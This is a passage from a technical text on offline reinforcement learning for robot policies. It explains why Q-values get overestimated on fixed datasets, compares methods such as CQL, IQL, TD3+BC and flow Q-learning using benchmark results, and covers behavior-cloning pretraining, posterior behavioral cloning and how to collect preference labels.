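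Agarwal and colleagues also trained agents on the complete training histories of DQN, an early deep Q-learning algorithm, with 50 million records for each of 60 Atari games. On a scale where the fully trained online agent scores 100%, the original DQN reached a median of 83% offline. With a newer optimizer, Adam, it reached 112%. When they cut the data to 10% on five games, two stronger algorithms still roughly matched the online agent, but with 1% their scores collapsed.

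Q-learning can therefore work on fixed data. A large record of a whole training run contains many of the actions that a learner might overestimate, along with their consequences. The risk is greatest when the data are narrow, such as when they come from a single half-trained policy or a single expert. Both are common choices for a first training stage.

### Why new experience helps and more training does not

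In online learning, an agent that overestimates an action soon tries it, gets less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can even be useful, because it leads the agent to explore what it does not know. An offline learner never tries the action, so the error stays. Training on a fixed preference set has a similar limitation, because the labels cover only behavior that appears in the pairs.

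More gradient steps can't replace that test. Each step reduces the gap between Q(s,a) and its target for recorded actions. The estimates for untried actions change only as a side effect, but the target depends on them. In the nine-action example, further training raised the bias from 1.3 to 13.4. Even the successful Atari agents got worse after too many updates. Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop by running the policies in the games, which a strictly offline learner cannot do.

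More data of the same kind may not help either. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on different amounts of expert data for HalfCheetah. The policies earned negative returns despite enormous Q-values, and adding data did not close the gap. A larger set of expert recordings contains very little information about what happens when the robot does something an expert would not do. Fixing this requires new interaction or an algorithm that is conservative about untried actions.

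### Signs of trouble

Q-values that keep growing are the clearest sign of a shift in actions, because their ceiling can be calculated in advance. If no step earns more than 1 point and γ is 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. In the drawer task, where the arm earns a single point for opening the drawer, the ceiling is 1. Estimates below the ceiling can still be far too high, so comparing them with real returns is better where a simulator is available. Fujimoto and colleagues did this by picking 100 recorded state-action pairs and running the current policy from each to the end of the episode.

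Either kind of shift can cause a policy with low training loss to perform poorly in rollouts. For a clone, this pattern suggests compounding error, especially if the robot starts well and gets worse as it moves away from recorded states. Testing the clone on held-out recordings won't reveal this error, because those states also come from the behavior policy. For a Q-learner, low loss means only that its estimates agree with targets computed from the same estimates. In the nine-action example, the estimates and targets agree on average once the bias reaches 13.4. Training a plain clone on the same data is a useful test. If the clone works and the Q-learner does not, untried actions are the likelier cause.

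Low loss is also an unreliable sign that a policy is ready for the next stage. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which pretraining loss did not predict performance after fine-tuning. Sometimes models with lower loss performed worse because they had become overconfident.

Large differences between seeds are weaker evidence, since online reinforcement learning also varies from run to run, but they are still worth checking. Two networks can fit the recorded actions equally well but give untried actions very different values, and repeated backups can magnify the difference. Fujimoto and colleagues saw something like this in their own algorithm, which they had designed to avoid untried actions. After slight changes to its settings, its value estimates on one HalfCheetah task became unstable for some seeds. The instability appeared only after 750,000 or more training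 iterations, so a single short run could easily have missed it.

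## Training a policy when the dataset has rewards

Behavior cloning ignores rewards. Ordinary Q-learning uses them, but on a fixed dataset it tends to choose untried actions whose values it has overestimated. Offline reinforcement learning algorithms use the rewards while limiting this error, so they are an alternative to cloning when the dataset has rewards. They are also used in the alignment stage, where a model fitted to preferences can supply the rewards.

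### Staying near the recorded behavior

Fujimoto and colleagues designed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in response to their fixed-buffer experiments. A generative model learns which actions are common in each state and proposes several candidates. A second network adjusts the candidates slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler version that clones the behavior policy, draws M actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

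The number of candidate actions, M, controls how far the policy can move from the data. With M = 1, the policy is the clone. If the clone takes some action 1% of the time, that action appears in about 10% of sets of 10 candidates and 63% of sets of 100. If the clone never proposes an action, that action's Q-value has no effect on the choice, however wrong it is.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, instead adds a cloning penalty to the standard algorithm TD3. The policy π(s) outputs one action, and training maximizes the average of

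Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)²

over the recorded states and actions. The penalty makes untried actions costly but does not rule them out. Suppose every recorded action in some state is 0, and the estimated Q-value rises by k for each unit that the action increases. The best action is then k/(2α). With k = 1 and α = 5, the policy moves 0.1 away from the data. If an error in the Q-values raises k to 10, the policy moves 1.0 away. TD3+BC therefore divides the Q-values by their average size, so that the penalty does not become negligible as the estimates grow. ReBRAC, a 2023 successor, also subtracts a cloning penalty from the targets for the Q-values.

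A squared penalty works poorly when the dataset contains different actions for the same situation. If half the recordings steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the average penalty is smallest at 0, which steers straight into the obstacle.

### Lowering the value of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, leaves the policy alone and changes the Q-values. It adds this penalty to the usual Q-learning loss:

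α · (log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded action)),

where the sum runs over all actions. The first term is a smooth version of the largest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one.

Suppose a state has three actions. The recorded action and one untried action both have estimated values of 1, while the other untried action is mistakenly estimated at 5. CQL's penalty pushes the recorded action's estimate up with a force of 0.98. It pushes the mistaken estimate down with a force of 0.96, and the other untried action's estimate down with a force of only 0.02. Among untried actions, CQL therefore acts most strongly on the overestimates that would otherwise mislead the policy.

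CQL is a practical form of pessimism. In theoretical versions, the learner subtracts a penalty from the reward that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the dataset contains that state and action. A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so CQL needs a substitute for counting. Too much pessimism is also a problem. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that CQL's Q-values became extremely negative on tasks for a simulated hand, and they had to regularize the network to correct this.

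### Learning values only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an untried action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all actions with an estimate of the best recorded one. They train a separate network, V(s), on the difference u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for recorded actions, with the loss

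τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

With τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates count equally, and V(s) is the average of the recorded Q-values. A higher τ gives underestimates more weight, which raises V(s). The resulting value is called an expectile.

Suppose the dataset contains three actions in one state, equally often, with Q-values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.5. For τ = 0.9, the loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

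0.9 × (0.9 − V) = 0.1 × [(V − 0.2) + (V − 0.4)].

The left side is 0.81 − 0.9V and the right side is 0.2V − 0.06, so V = 0.87/1.1, or about 0.79. Other values of τ work the same way:

| τ | V(s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 |

V(s) approaches 0.9 but can't exceed it. An untried action with a mistaken estimate of 5 would not change any number in the table.

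IQL then moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV(s′), which carries value backward from one recorded state to the previous one. It uses separate networks for V and Q so that a lucky outcome doesn't make an action look better than it is. Suppose bumping the drawer front opens it by chance once in 20 attempts. If IQL took an expectile over individual outcomes, that one success would make bumping look good. Instead, Q averages over the outcomes of each action, and V is trained toward an expectile of those averages across actions.

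The last step turns these values into a policy by weighted cloning. It maximizes the average of

exp(η · (Q(s,a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

over the recorded data, so actions with higher advantages count for more. For a sufficiently flexible policy, this gives the same tilt as the KL-regularized formula for alignment, with the advantage as the reward, the behavior policy as the reference and η = 1/β. In the example, the three actions start with a probability of 1/3 each. With η = 3, their probabilities become 0.09, 0.17 and 0.74. With η = 10, the best action gets 0.99.

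Kostrikov and colleagues used an expectile of τ = 0.7 and η = 3 for tasks where a robot runs, and τ = 0.9 and η = 10 for mazes. They prove that V(s) converges to the best recorded value as τ approaches 1, but very high values of τ make training harder. A high τ also favors recorded actions that the Q-network overestimates, so IQL reduces the problem of selecting overestimated actions without removing it.

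### Improving the policy only once

With τ = 0.5, IQL becomes a one-step method. It estimates the Q-values of the behavior policy and uses them to improve the policy once. It never evaluates the new policy, which could require unreliable value estimates for actions that aren't in the dataset.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one step of policy improvement with iterative improvement, using the same KL penalty for both. On D4RL's medium datasets for three running robots, the one-step version averaged 75 and the iterative version 59. They attribute the gap partly to repeated use of the same data, since each round of improvement selects errors in the Q-values and the next round builds on them. The iterative version did better on random data, averaging 10 against 7, because one step isn't enough when the behavior policy is poor.

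Kostrikov and colleagues compare the one-step method with IQL in a small maze, using a dataset of one perfect trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method values each cell by what happened next in the recordings, which was mostly random wandering, so its value estimates fade a short distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 values each cell by the best recorded continuation and finds a nearly optimal route.

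### Learned simulators and requested returns

Model-based methods use the dataset to train a simulator, then train the policy inside it. The simulator is usually an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the reward. In MOPO, from 2020, the policy receives

average predicted reward − λ × disagreement between the networks.

If the networks predict similar positions for the gripper, the penalty is small. If their predictions are far apart, the data probably contain little about that action, and a larger penalty discourages the policy from choosing it. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a low reward when the predictions differ too much, and COMBO applies CQL's penalty to simulated experience. These methods can learn from combinations of states and actions that are not in the dataset, but the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

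Model-based methods have a weak record. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine datasets. Outside the running-robot tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain behavior cloning. Earlier implementations had given these methods the environment's true rule for ending an episode, which a real user might not have. The way they train the policy may be part of the problem. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's simulator with ReBRAC, the result beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

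Return-conditioned sequence models don't use Q-values. Decision Transformer (2021) learns to predict each recorded action from the preceding states and actions and the return still to come. The user then specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with one. Training is supervised, so it can't overestimate the values of untried actions. But the model has few good examples to learn from if high returns are rare, as in the ten-choice task described earlier.

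### How the methods compared in 2021

Kostrikov and colleagues tested most of these approaches on D4RL. The first column below shows the average score across nine running-robot datasets, and the second shows the average across six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze.

| Method | Running robots | AntMaze | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 52 | 17 | 10 |
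| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 74 | 22 | 10 |
| Decision Transformer | 75 | 19 | 960 |
| One-step improvement | 76 | 21 | About 20 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 | 20 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 80 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 20 |

On the running robots, cloning the best tenth of the episodes comes within four points of the top score. Those datasets contain good episodes, and the rewards are mostly useful for identifying them. The larger mazes have few or no good episodes, so a method has to join pieces of several episodes. Only CQL and IQL do this well. On D4RL's kitchen demonstrations, the average score was 52 for cloning, 53 for IQL and 48 for CQL, so the rewards made almost no difference.

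### Flow policies

Many of the policies in these comparisons sample continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak and can't represent "left or right but not straight ahead". A flow policy can represent this because it starts from random noise, z, and moves it in several small steps until it becomes an action, so different noise can lead to different kinds of action.

The difficulty is how to improve such a policy with Q-values. The obvious method sends the gradient back through every step of the flow, which is slow and often unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, train the flow only by cloning and train a second policy, μ, that produces an action in one step. This second policy maximizes the average of

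Q(s, μ(s,z)) − α · ‖μ(s,z) − flow(s,z)‖².

The penalty compares the two policies on the same noise. If the flow maps a noise sample z to a left turn, the penalty pulls μ toward a left turn for that z, rather than toward the average of left and right. The robot uses only μ, so it also acts faster.

Flow Q-learning had an average success rate of 44% over 50 OGBench tasks with rewards, compared with 31% for ReBRAC, 23% for IQL and 3% for cloning. A version of flow Q-learning that differed only in sending gradients back through the flow reached 29%, so the way of improving the policy mattered more than the flow. The comparison is unfair to cloning, because the recorded robots pursue random goals and cloning has no way to identify which goal earns the reward. On Adroit, which includes human demonstrations, the scores were much closer, with 59 for ReBRAC, 52 for flow Q-learning and 48 for cloning.

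Researchers have since published many variants. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen and Yoo, 2025) trains a one-step policy without a second network to copy and reports much better D4RL scores than a multistep diffusion policy. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) lists seven representative flow methods for offline learning. This work still uses the older algorithms. For example, *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) introduces a new flow policy but learns its values with IQL, typically with τ = 0.7.

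### More data and longer tasks

If untried actions were the only problem, enough varied data would solve it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with datasets of up to 1 billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. The four simulated tasks included rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To make learning as easy as they could, they used exact object positions instead of images and set no goals outside the range of the data.

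Four methods were tested: soft actor-critic with a behavior-cloning penalty, a contrastive method, a flow policy trained by behavior cloning, and IQL. None solved every task, and none made any progress on the task with eight cubes. As the data grew, success rates often stopped improving well below 100%, and a network 35 times larger did not fix this.

Park and colleagues trace much of the failure to the length of the tasks. They built a simple test in which an agent must choose correctly between two actions in up to 4,096 states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Although the dataset covers both actions evenly, ordinary Q-learning accumulated large errors, which grew with distance from the goal. Each backup adds a small error, and the value of the goal must pass through thousands of backups to reach the first state.

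One remedy is to add up the recorded rewards for n steps before using an estimated value. With n = 64, it takes only 64 backups to carry the goal's value across 4,096 states. Park and colleagues found that this greatly improved results on several of the robot tasks. They also proposed SHARSA, in which a high-level policy suggests several subgoals, a value function picks the best, and a policy trained by behavioral cloning tries to reach it. SHARSA was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not fully solve them.

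These shortcuts assume the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches. If the robot fumbles within the 64 steps, the target includes the fumbling. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and a deterministic environment. Preference labels also come from comparing short segments, so they could miss delayed consequences for a similar reason.

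### When cloning is enough

Kumar and colleagues compare worst-case guarantees for cloning and pessimistic learning in tasks where the total return is at most 1. With S states, N recorded steps, an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) and coverage coefficient C, the bounds on the expected loss are, up to constants and logarithms:

- **Cloning:** (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- **Pessimistic learning:** √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

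If the data come from an optimal policy, C is 1 and the first cloning term disappears. The remaining loss is the smallest that any method can guarantee, so rewards offer no advantage in the worst case. But if C is 1.01 and H is 100, the first cloning term is 0.5, half the largest possible return. More data can't reduce that term, whereas both terms for pessimistic learning shrink toward zero as N grows.

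A policy may be able to improve on even good demonstrations if success depends on only a few moments. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but has to close its gripper precisely. Training with rewards can teach the policy that most approaches work, whereas behavior cloning trains it to copy every detail of the demonstrated ones.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks with camera images, using the same amount of data in each case. The table shows success rates in percent. The noisy data include failed attempts.

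| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33 | 23 | 52 | 92 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15 | 12 | 24 | 86 |

Failures were very useful here because the rewards marked them as failures. The untuned column also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether CQL beats cloning. The results were less clear with human demonstrations. Tuned CQL did slightly better than cloning at hammering, about as well at turning a pen, and worse at opening a door. CQL failed on Mandlekar and colleagues' can-placing test, which is another reason not to assume that rewards will help.

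Cloning is a sensible choice when the demonstrations are consistently good and cover the situations the robot will meet. Offline reinforcement learning is more useful when the data mix successes and failures, the rewards are reliable, and success requires joining parts of different episodes. Cloning only the best episodes is an easy way to test whether the more complicated methods are worth the effort.

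Many datasets from physical robots have no rewards. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted cloning step of methods like IQL but replaces the advantage with a different score. Given the situation and the recorded action, a network predicts which outcome followed, choosing from a set in which the other outcomes are unrelated. Examples get more weight, within fixed limits, when the network can easily identify the real outcome. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 real-robot tasks with three types of robot. However, the score only measures how distinctive an outcome is, so it can also favor unwanted outcomes that are easy to recognize, such as a knocked-over cup.

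### What tuning costs

Each of these algorithms has at least one setting, such as M, α, τ or η, that controls how closely to follow the data. The best value depends on the dataset, and researchers usually find it by running many policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) measured how much this matters by calculating the best return a user could expect after trying a given number of randomly chosen policies. For the one-legged robot Hopper, cloning and CQL were almost equal with one try, at 1,794 and 1,773. With three tries, cloning led by 2,179 to 2,072. CQL reached 2,832 only after 30 tries.

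In their experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged 100 episodes for each evaluation. Testing 30 policies that thoroughly would take 3,000 episodes, or 50 hours on a physical robot if each lasted a minute. Running fewer episodes saves time but gives noisier results. Jackson and colleagues found that some Hopper policies had excellent best episodes but poor averages. A user who tried several policies once each could easily pick one of these. Early in the search, more testing sometimes led to a worse choice.

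Jackson and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of test episodes and drew each one's settings at random from the ranges its inventors had published. ReBRAC had the best result at one or more testing budgets on five of nine datasets, and IQL on four. A combination of the two, which weights ReBRAC's cloning penalty by the estimated advantage, outperformed ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and IQL on seven. This comparison is stronger evidence than most published scores, which often reflect different amounts of tuning. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ReBRAC was tuned extensively for each dataset to get its published results, while older methods such as IQL use the same settings for similar tasks.

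Sensible defaults help but can fail. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a single poor choice, such as too high a τ or unnormalized rewards, cut IQL's total score by 14% to 17%. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still describes choosing τ without access to the environment as a key challenge. Some adjustments need only the training data. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL by watching its Q-values and reduced the network's capacity when those values became extremely negative, though they acknowledge that this does not solve every tuning problem. If a user can test only two or three policies, cloning is the safer first choice, even when the dataset has rewards.

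## Pretraining the policy without preference labels

When a dataset has no rewards, the first stage is usually behavior cloning. An engineer chooses the recordings, the policy class, the loss and the stopping point, then saves the resulting policy as the reference for the alignment stage. Some methods instead pretrain a representation for many tasks, or use preferences during pretraining.

### Which recordings to clone

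Cloning needs no preference labels, so it can use all of D, as Shan and colleagues did. Hejna and colleagues cloned only the segments in D_pref, ignoring the labels, but noted that any dataset would do. One of their preference sets had 2,500 segments of 64 steps, which cover at most 160,000 of the 625,000 recorded steps. Unlabeled recordings are easy to collect, so cloning all of D seems the better default if the recordings come from the intended task.

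One policy can also learn several tasks at once. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a single policy on 25 demonstrations of each of 16 tasks from Libero, a simulated manipulation benchmark. The policy received camera images and an encoding of the task's written description. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks.

### Two ways around an obstacle

The obstacle example from the previous section shows why the policy class matters. Half of the recordings pass the obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A Gaussian policy fitted by maximum likelihood matches the mean and variance of these actions, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If steering commands between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the obstacle, 38% of the policy's commands cause a collision. More recordings of the same kind would not change this, because the policy is already the best Gaussian fit to them.

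Fixing the variance, as Hejna and colleagues did on Meta-World, gives the squared-error version of cloning, which has the same problem.

The alignment stage can't easily repair such a policy. If the reference has separate peaks at left and right, preferences can shift probability from one to the other. With a reward 1 point higher for left and β = 0.5, the tilting formula raises the probability of left from 50% to 88%. A single Gaussian has no separate left peak to raise, so alignment has to move its mean.

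### The denoising loss

A diffusion policy can represent both routes. Shan and colleagues clone with the standard denoising loss, which works as follows:

1. Draw a recorded state s and action a from D.
2. Draw a noise level t between 1 and T, and random noise ε from a standard normal distribution.
3. Mix the action with the noise: aₜ = √cₜ · a + √(1 − cₜ) · ε. The number cₜ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest.
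4. Have the network predict the noise from aₜ, s and t.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between ε and its prediction.

The mixing formula gives the same result as adding a little noise t times in a row, so training can reach any noise level in one step.

This loss is also a squared error, but it doesn't steer the robot into the obstacle. For a recorded left turn, a = −1, with cₜ = 0.64 and ε = 0.5, the noisy action is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.5. It could also have come from a right turn, but only with noise of −2.17, which is much less likely. Comparing the two normal densities gives a 90% chance that the original action was left. The best prediction of the noise is the average of the two possible values, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.24, which corresponds to an original action of −0.80.

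The network therefore still averages, but mostly over recorded actions close to the noisy one. As the noise level falls, the average becomes almost purely left or right. The policy removes some of the predicted noise at each step, so it ends near one of the two routes. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 8 denoising steps to choose an action in Libero, and 16 on a physical robot.

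A low denoising error for an action is a sign that the policy is likely to produce it, but calculating log π(a|s) exactly takes too much computation. This complicates alignment, since many preference losses use that value directly.

### The flow-matching loss

Flow policies use a similar loss. Training draws random noise z and a time u between 0 and 1, then forms a point on the straight line from the noise to the recorded action:

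x = (1 − u) · z + u · a.

The network v predicts the direction of travel along that line, and the loss is

‖v(x, s, u) − (a − z)‖².

To act, the policy follows the predicted direction from u = 0 to u = 1. As with denoising, the network learns an average direction at each point, and this average gets closer to one route's direction as the point approaches that route.

### When to stop and what to save

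Training loss can keep falling while the policy memorizes its recordings. Published experiments often use a fixed training length. For example, Hejna and colleagues cloned for the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps when the policy received object positions, and for 80,000 of 200,000 when it received images and had the larger preference set. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, helped every method they tested.

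They also tested each policy in 25 episodes every 5,000 steps, or every 2,500 with images. They averaged the results over eight neighboring checkpoints and over random seeds, then reported the highest average. This assumes that someone can stop training before the policy overfits, which is easy with a simulator. Without one, a sensible compromise is to hold out some recordings, save several checkpoints around when the held-out loss stops improving, and test a few of them on the robot. The robot tests are useful because the held-out loss can reveal memorization but not compounding error.

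The alignment method determines what to save. A penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) compares the new policy's probabilities with the reference's, so it requires a frozen copy of the cloned network. Shan and colleagues use KL(π_ref‖π), which requires samples from the reference. They assume that the clone closely matches the behavior policy and draw those samples from D instead, so they need to keep the dataset. Hejna and colleagues' main method has no reference policy and uses the clone only as a starting point. Saving both the network and the data is safest.

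### What makes a good starting point

A policy's success rate before alignment only partly indicates how much alignment can improve it. Two policies may succeed equally often overall, but in a given situation one may always repeat the same mistake while the other sometimes acts correctly. Further training can reinforce the correct action there only in the second policy.

Wagenmaker and colleagues formalize this as demonstrator action coverage. A policy π has coverage κ > 0 if, for every state, action and step of the episode,

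π(a|s) ≥ κ · π_demo(a|s),

where π_demo is the behavior policy that produced the demonstrations. If the demonstrator takes an action 10% of the time and κ is 0.2, the policy must take it at least 2% of the time. It may then need 50 attempts on average to produce an action that the demonstrator produces once in ten. Coverage does not guarantee that later training will succeed, but without it, training may be unable to match even the demonstrator.

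They use an example with one state and three actions to prove that plain cloning can fail this test. The demonstrator takes the first action 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. Only one of the rare actions earns a reward, and the learner doesn't know which. With five recordings, there is an 82% chance (0.96⁵) that neither rare action appears. The clone then always takes the first action and earns nothing. Using the clone to collect more experience doesn't help, because it never tries the other two actions. A learner that relies on this experience can only guess between them, so in at least one of the two possible cases it loses half a point or more on average.

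### A useful action missing from five recordings

Suppose a state has two actions, the demonstrator takes the useful one 10% of the time, and the dataset records the state five times. The useful action is missing from all five records with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and when it is missing, cloning gives it zero probability. Cloning's estimate is right on average over many possible datasets, because it overestimates the action's probability when the action does appear, but this doesn't help an engineer who has only one dataset.

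The remedy that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose, posterior behavioral cloning, takes account of uncertainty about the demonstrator. Before seeing any data, assume that every probability p of taking the useful action is equally plausible. Five recordings of the other action have probability (1 − p)⁵, which favors small values of p but does not rule out moderate ones. The average of p under the updated beliefs is 1/7. With A possible actions, the general formula for this posterior mean is

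(times the action was recorded + 1) / (times the state was recorded + A).

With plenty of data, it approaches the clone. If the useful action appeared in 10 of 100 recordings, the posterior mean would be 11/102, or 10.8%.

Using the posterior mean alone would be risky, because the missing action might be a disaster instead of an improvement. If this happened at each step of a ten-step episode, a policy that took the missing action 1/7 of the time would avoid it throughout only 21% of episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore use a mixture:

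π = (1 − α) · clone + α · smoothed posterior mean,

where α is 1 divided by the largest of A, the number of steps H, and log(HT), and T is the number of recorded episodes. For ten steps and 50 episodes, α is 0.1. Their proof also smooths the posterior mean further by replacing the added 1 with λ/A and the added A with λ, where λ is the larger of A and 4 log(HT). Here λ is about 24.9, so the smoothed value is 12.4/29.9, or 0.42, and the mixture takes the missing action 4.2% of the time.

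| Policy | Probability of the useful action | Average visits to the state before taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10% | 10 |
| Plain clone | 0 | Never takes it |
| Posterior mean | 14.3% | 7 |
| Mixture without the extra smoothing | 1.4% | 70 |
| Mixture used in the proof | 4.2% | 24 |

If the missing action were a disaster at every step, the mixture used in the proof would still avoid it in 65% of episodes.

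Up to constants, this mixture has the same worst-case bound on expected loss as plain cloning. Ignoring logarithms, its coverage is about 1/(A + H) for actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. No method that matches cloning's bound can guarantee coverage much above 1/A, so the mixture is nearly optimal when episodes are short relative to the number of actions.

Adding the same amount of random behavior in every state works less well. With two actions, acting at random 1% of the time produces at least one wrong action in 39% of 100-step episodes, even in states where the recordings make the right action clear. To keep cloning's guarantee, the amount of random behavior has to shrink as the dataset grows, and in the worst case coverage shrinks with it. Posterior behavioral cloning adds variety mainly where recordings are scarce, which does little harm because the clone may be wrong there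 anyway.

### Adding noise where the data are thin

Counting is impractical for robots, so the practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement between networks:

1. Make several resampled versions of D by drawing recordings at random with replacement.
2. Train one network on each version to predict the recorded action from the state.
3. Measure how much the networks' predictions vary in each state.
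4. Train a diffusion policy on D as usual, but add random noise to each recorded action, with more noise where the predictions vary more.

Every step is supervised learning. The extra computation comes from the set of prediction networks, with 5 used in the Libero experiments, 10 on the physical robot and up to 100 on Robomimic. A weight, also called α, scales the noise, and a value of 1 usually worked well. Larger values could hurt the policy both before and after fine-tuning.

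The guarantee for the mixture does not automatically apply to this version. The noise spreads out around recorded actions, so it may never reach a useful action far from all of them. It could also do harm at the obstacle, where the prediction networks disagree because each averages left and right turns in slightly different proportions. The resulting noise could push some training actions toward the middle.

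### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Before fine-tuning, posterior behavioral cloning and plain cloning had success rates within 2 percentage points of each other on each of three Robomimic tasks. Across the 16 Libero tasks, posterior behavioral cloning averaged 23.5% and plain cloning averaged 22.2%.

Their results diverged after further training. In one set of experiments, Wagenmaker and colleagues ran each pretrained policy 2,000 times and used the successes and failures to train a Q-function with IQL. At each step, the improved policy drew several actions from the pretrained one and took the action with the highest Q-value. The table shows success rates in percent. "Uniform noise" means cloning with the same amount of noise added in every state, with the amount tuned for each setting.

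| Task | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Uniform noise | Posterior behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 20 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Move a can | 300 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Fit a square nut | 300 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero | 25 per task | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

Gains were largest on the tasks with few demonstrations, as the theory predicts, although the tasks also differ in other ways. The gain on the nut task was smaller than the standard error. Uniform noise gave much of the benefit on two Robomimic tasks, so it is a reasonable first experiment for anyone who doesn't want to train extra networks.

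Posterior behavioral cloning also helped with other fine-tuning methods. With DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise a diffusion policy starts from, it needed about half as much experience as plain cloning to reach 75% success on the cube and can tasks. With DPPO, which changes the policy's weights, it needed about half as much on the nut task.

A further test on the cube task examined whether the more varied policy helped by collecting better data or by offering better actions to choose from. The success rate was 82.7% when the plain clone collected the experience and the varied policy supplied the final actions, but only 29.4% with the roles reversed. The gain therefore came from the better actions.

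For the physical test, Wagenmaker and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations of a WidowX robot arm putting corn in a pot. They then improved the policy on that task and on picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations, using 100 further attempts per task. The table shows successes out of 20 test attempts.

| Task | Plain cloning, before | Plain cloning, after | Posterior behavioral cloning, before | Posterior behavioral cloning, after |
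|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Pick up banana | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

The samples are small, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 for the final difference on the corn task and 0.10 on the banana task. The reported results for both methods use the best of several settings. They agree with the simulations but would be weak evidence alone.

All of this fine-tuning used success rewards from new attempts, so the results only indirectly support using posterior behavioral cloning before preference alignment. If labelers compare only segments cut from D, their labels don't show whether an action missing from D is good, even if the policy now takes it more often. The method therefore looks most promising when labelers will also judge new behavior from the pretrained policy.

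### When cloning first does harm

Hejna and colleagues found that cloning before preference training helped in some cases and hurt in others. They suggest that it helps when the policy should stay close to the data, especially if out-of-distribution actions are harmful.

Their preference loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two segments in each pair, so many policies can achieve the same loss. Some of these policies give high probability to actions that appear nowhere in the data, so the starting point can matter. Cloning starts the search near recorded behavior, and an extra term in the loss, which gives less weight to the rejected segment, also favors recorded actions.

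The harm from cloning is harder to explain. Cloning copies failures, and the recordings vary widely in quality. In Drawer Open, 60% of recorded episodes succeeded, compared with only 16% in Button Press. Cloning also uses part of a fixed training budget. Either could make a clone a poor starting point, but neither is an established cause. Hejna and colleagues skipped cloning in their experiments with human preferences on D4RL's running robots.

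Skipping pretraining is riskier for the diffusion policies of Shan and colleagues, who simplify their alignment loss by assuming that the policy already fits D well, which an untrained network does not. For a Gaussian policy, it is worth training once from a behavior-cloned policy and once from scratch, with the same total number of steps, before assuming that pretraining helps.

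## Collecting the preference set

Whoever builds the preference set chooses how long the segments are, which pairs to compare, how many labels to collect, who or what supplies them, and how to treat ties. The training algorithm also depends on an assumption about why a labeler prefers one segment to another.

### What a preference means

In the two earlier clips, the drawer stays shut while the gripper moves toward the handle in one and away from it in the other. In this example, each clip lasts two steps, and each step subtracts 1 point until the drawer is open.

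Most work assumes that people compare partial returns, meaning the discounted rewards inside each segment:

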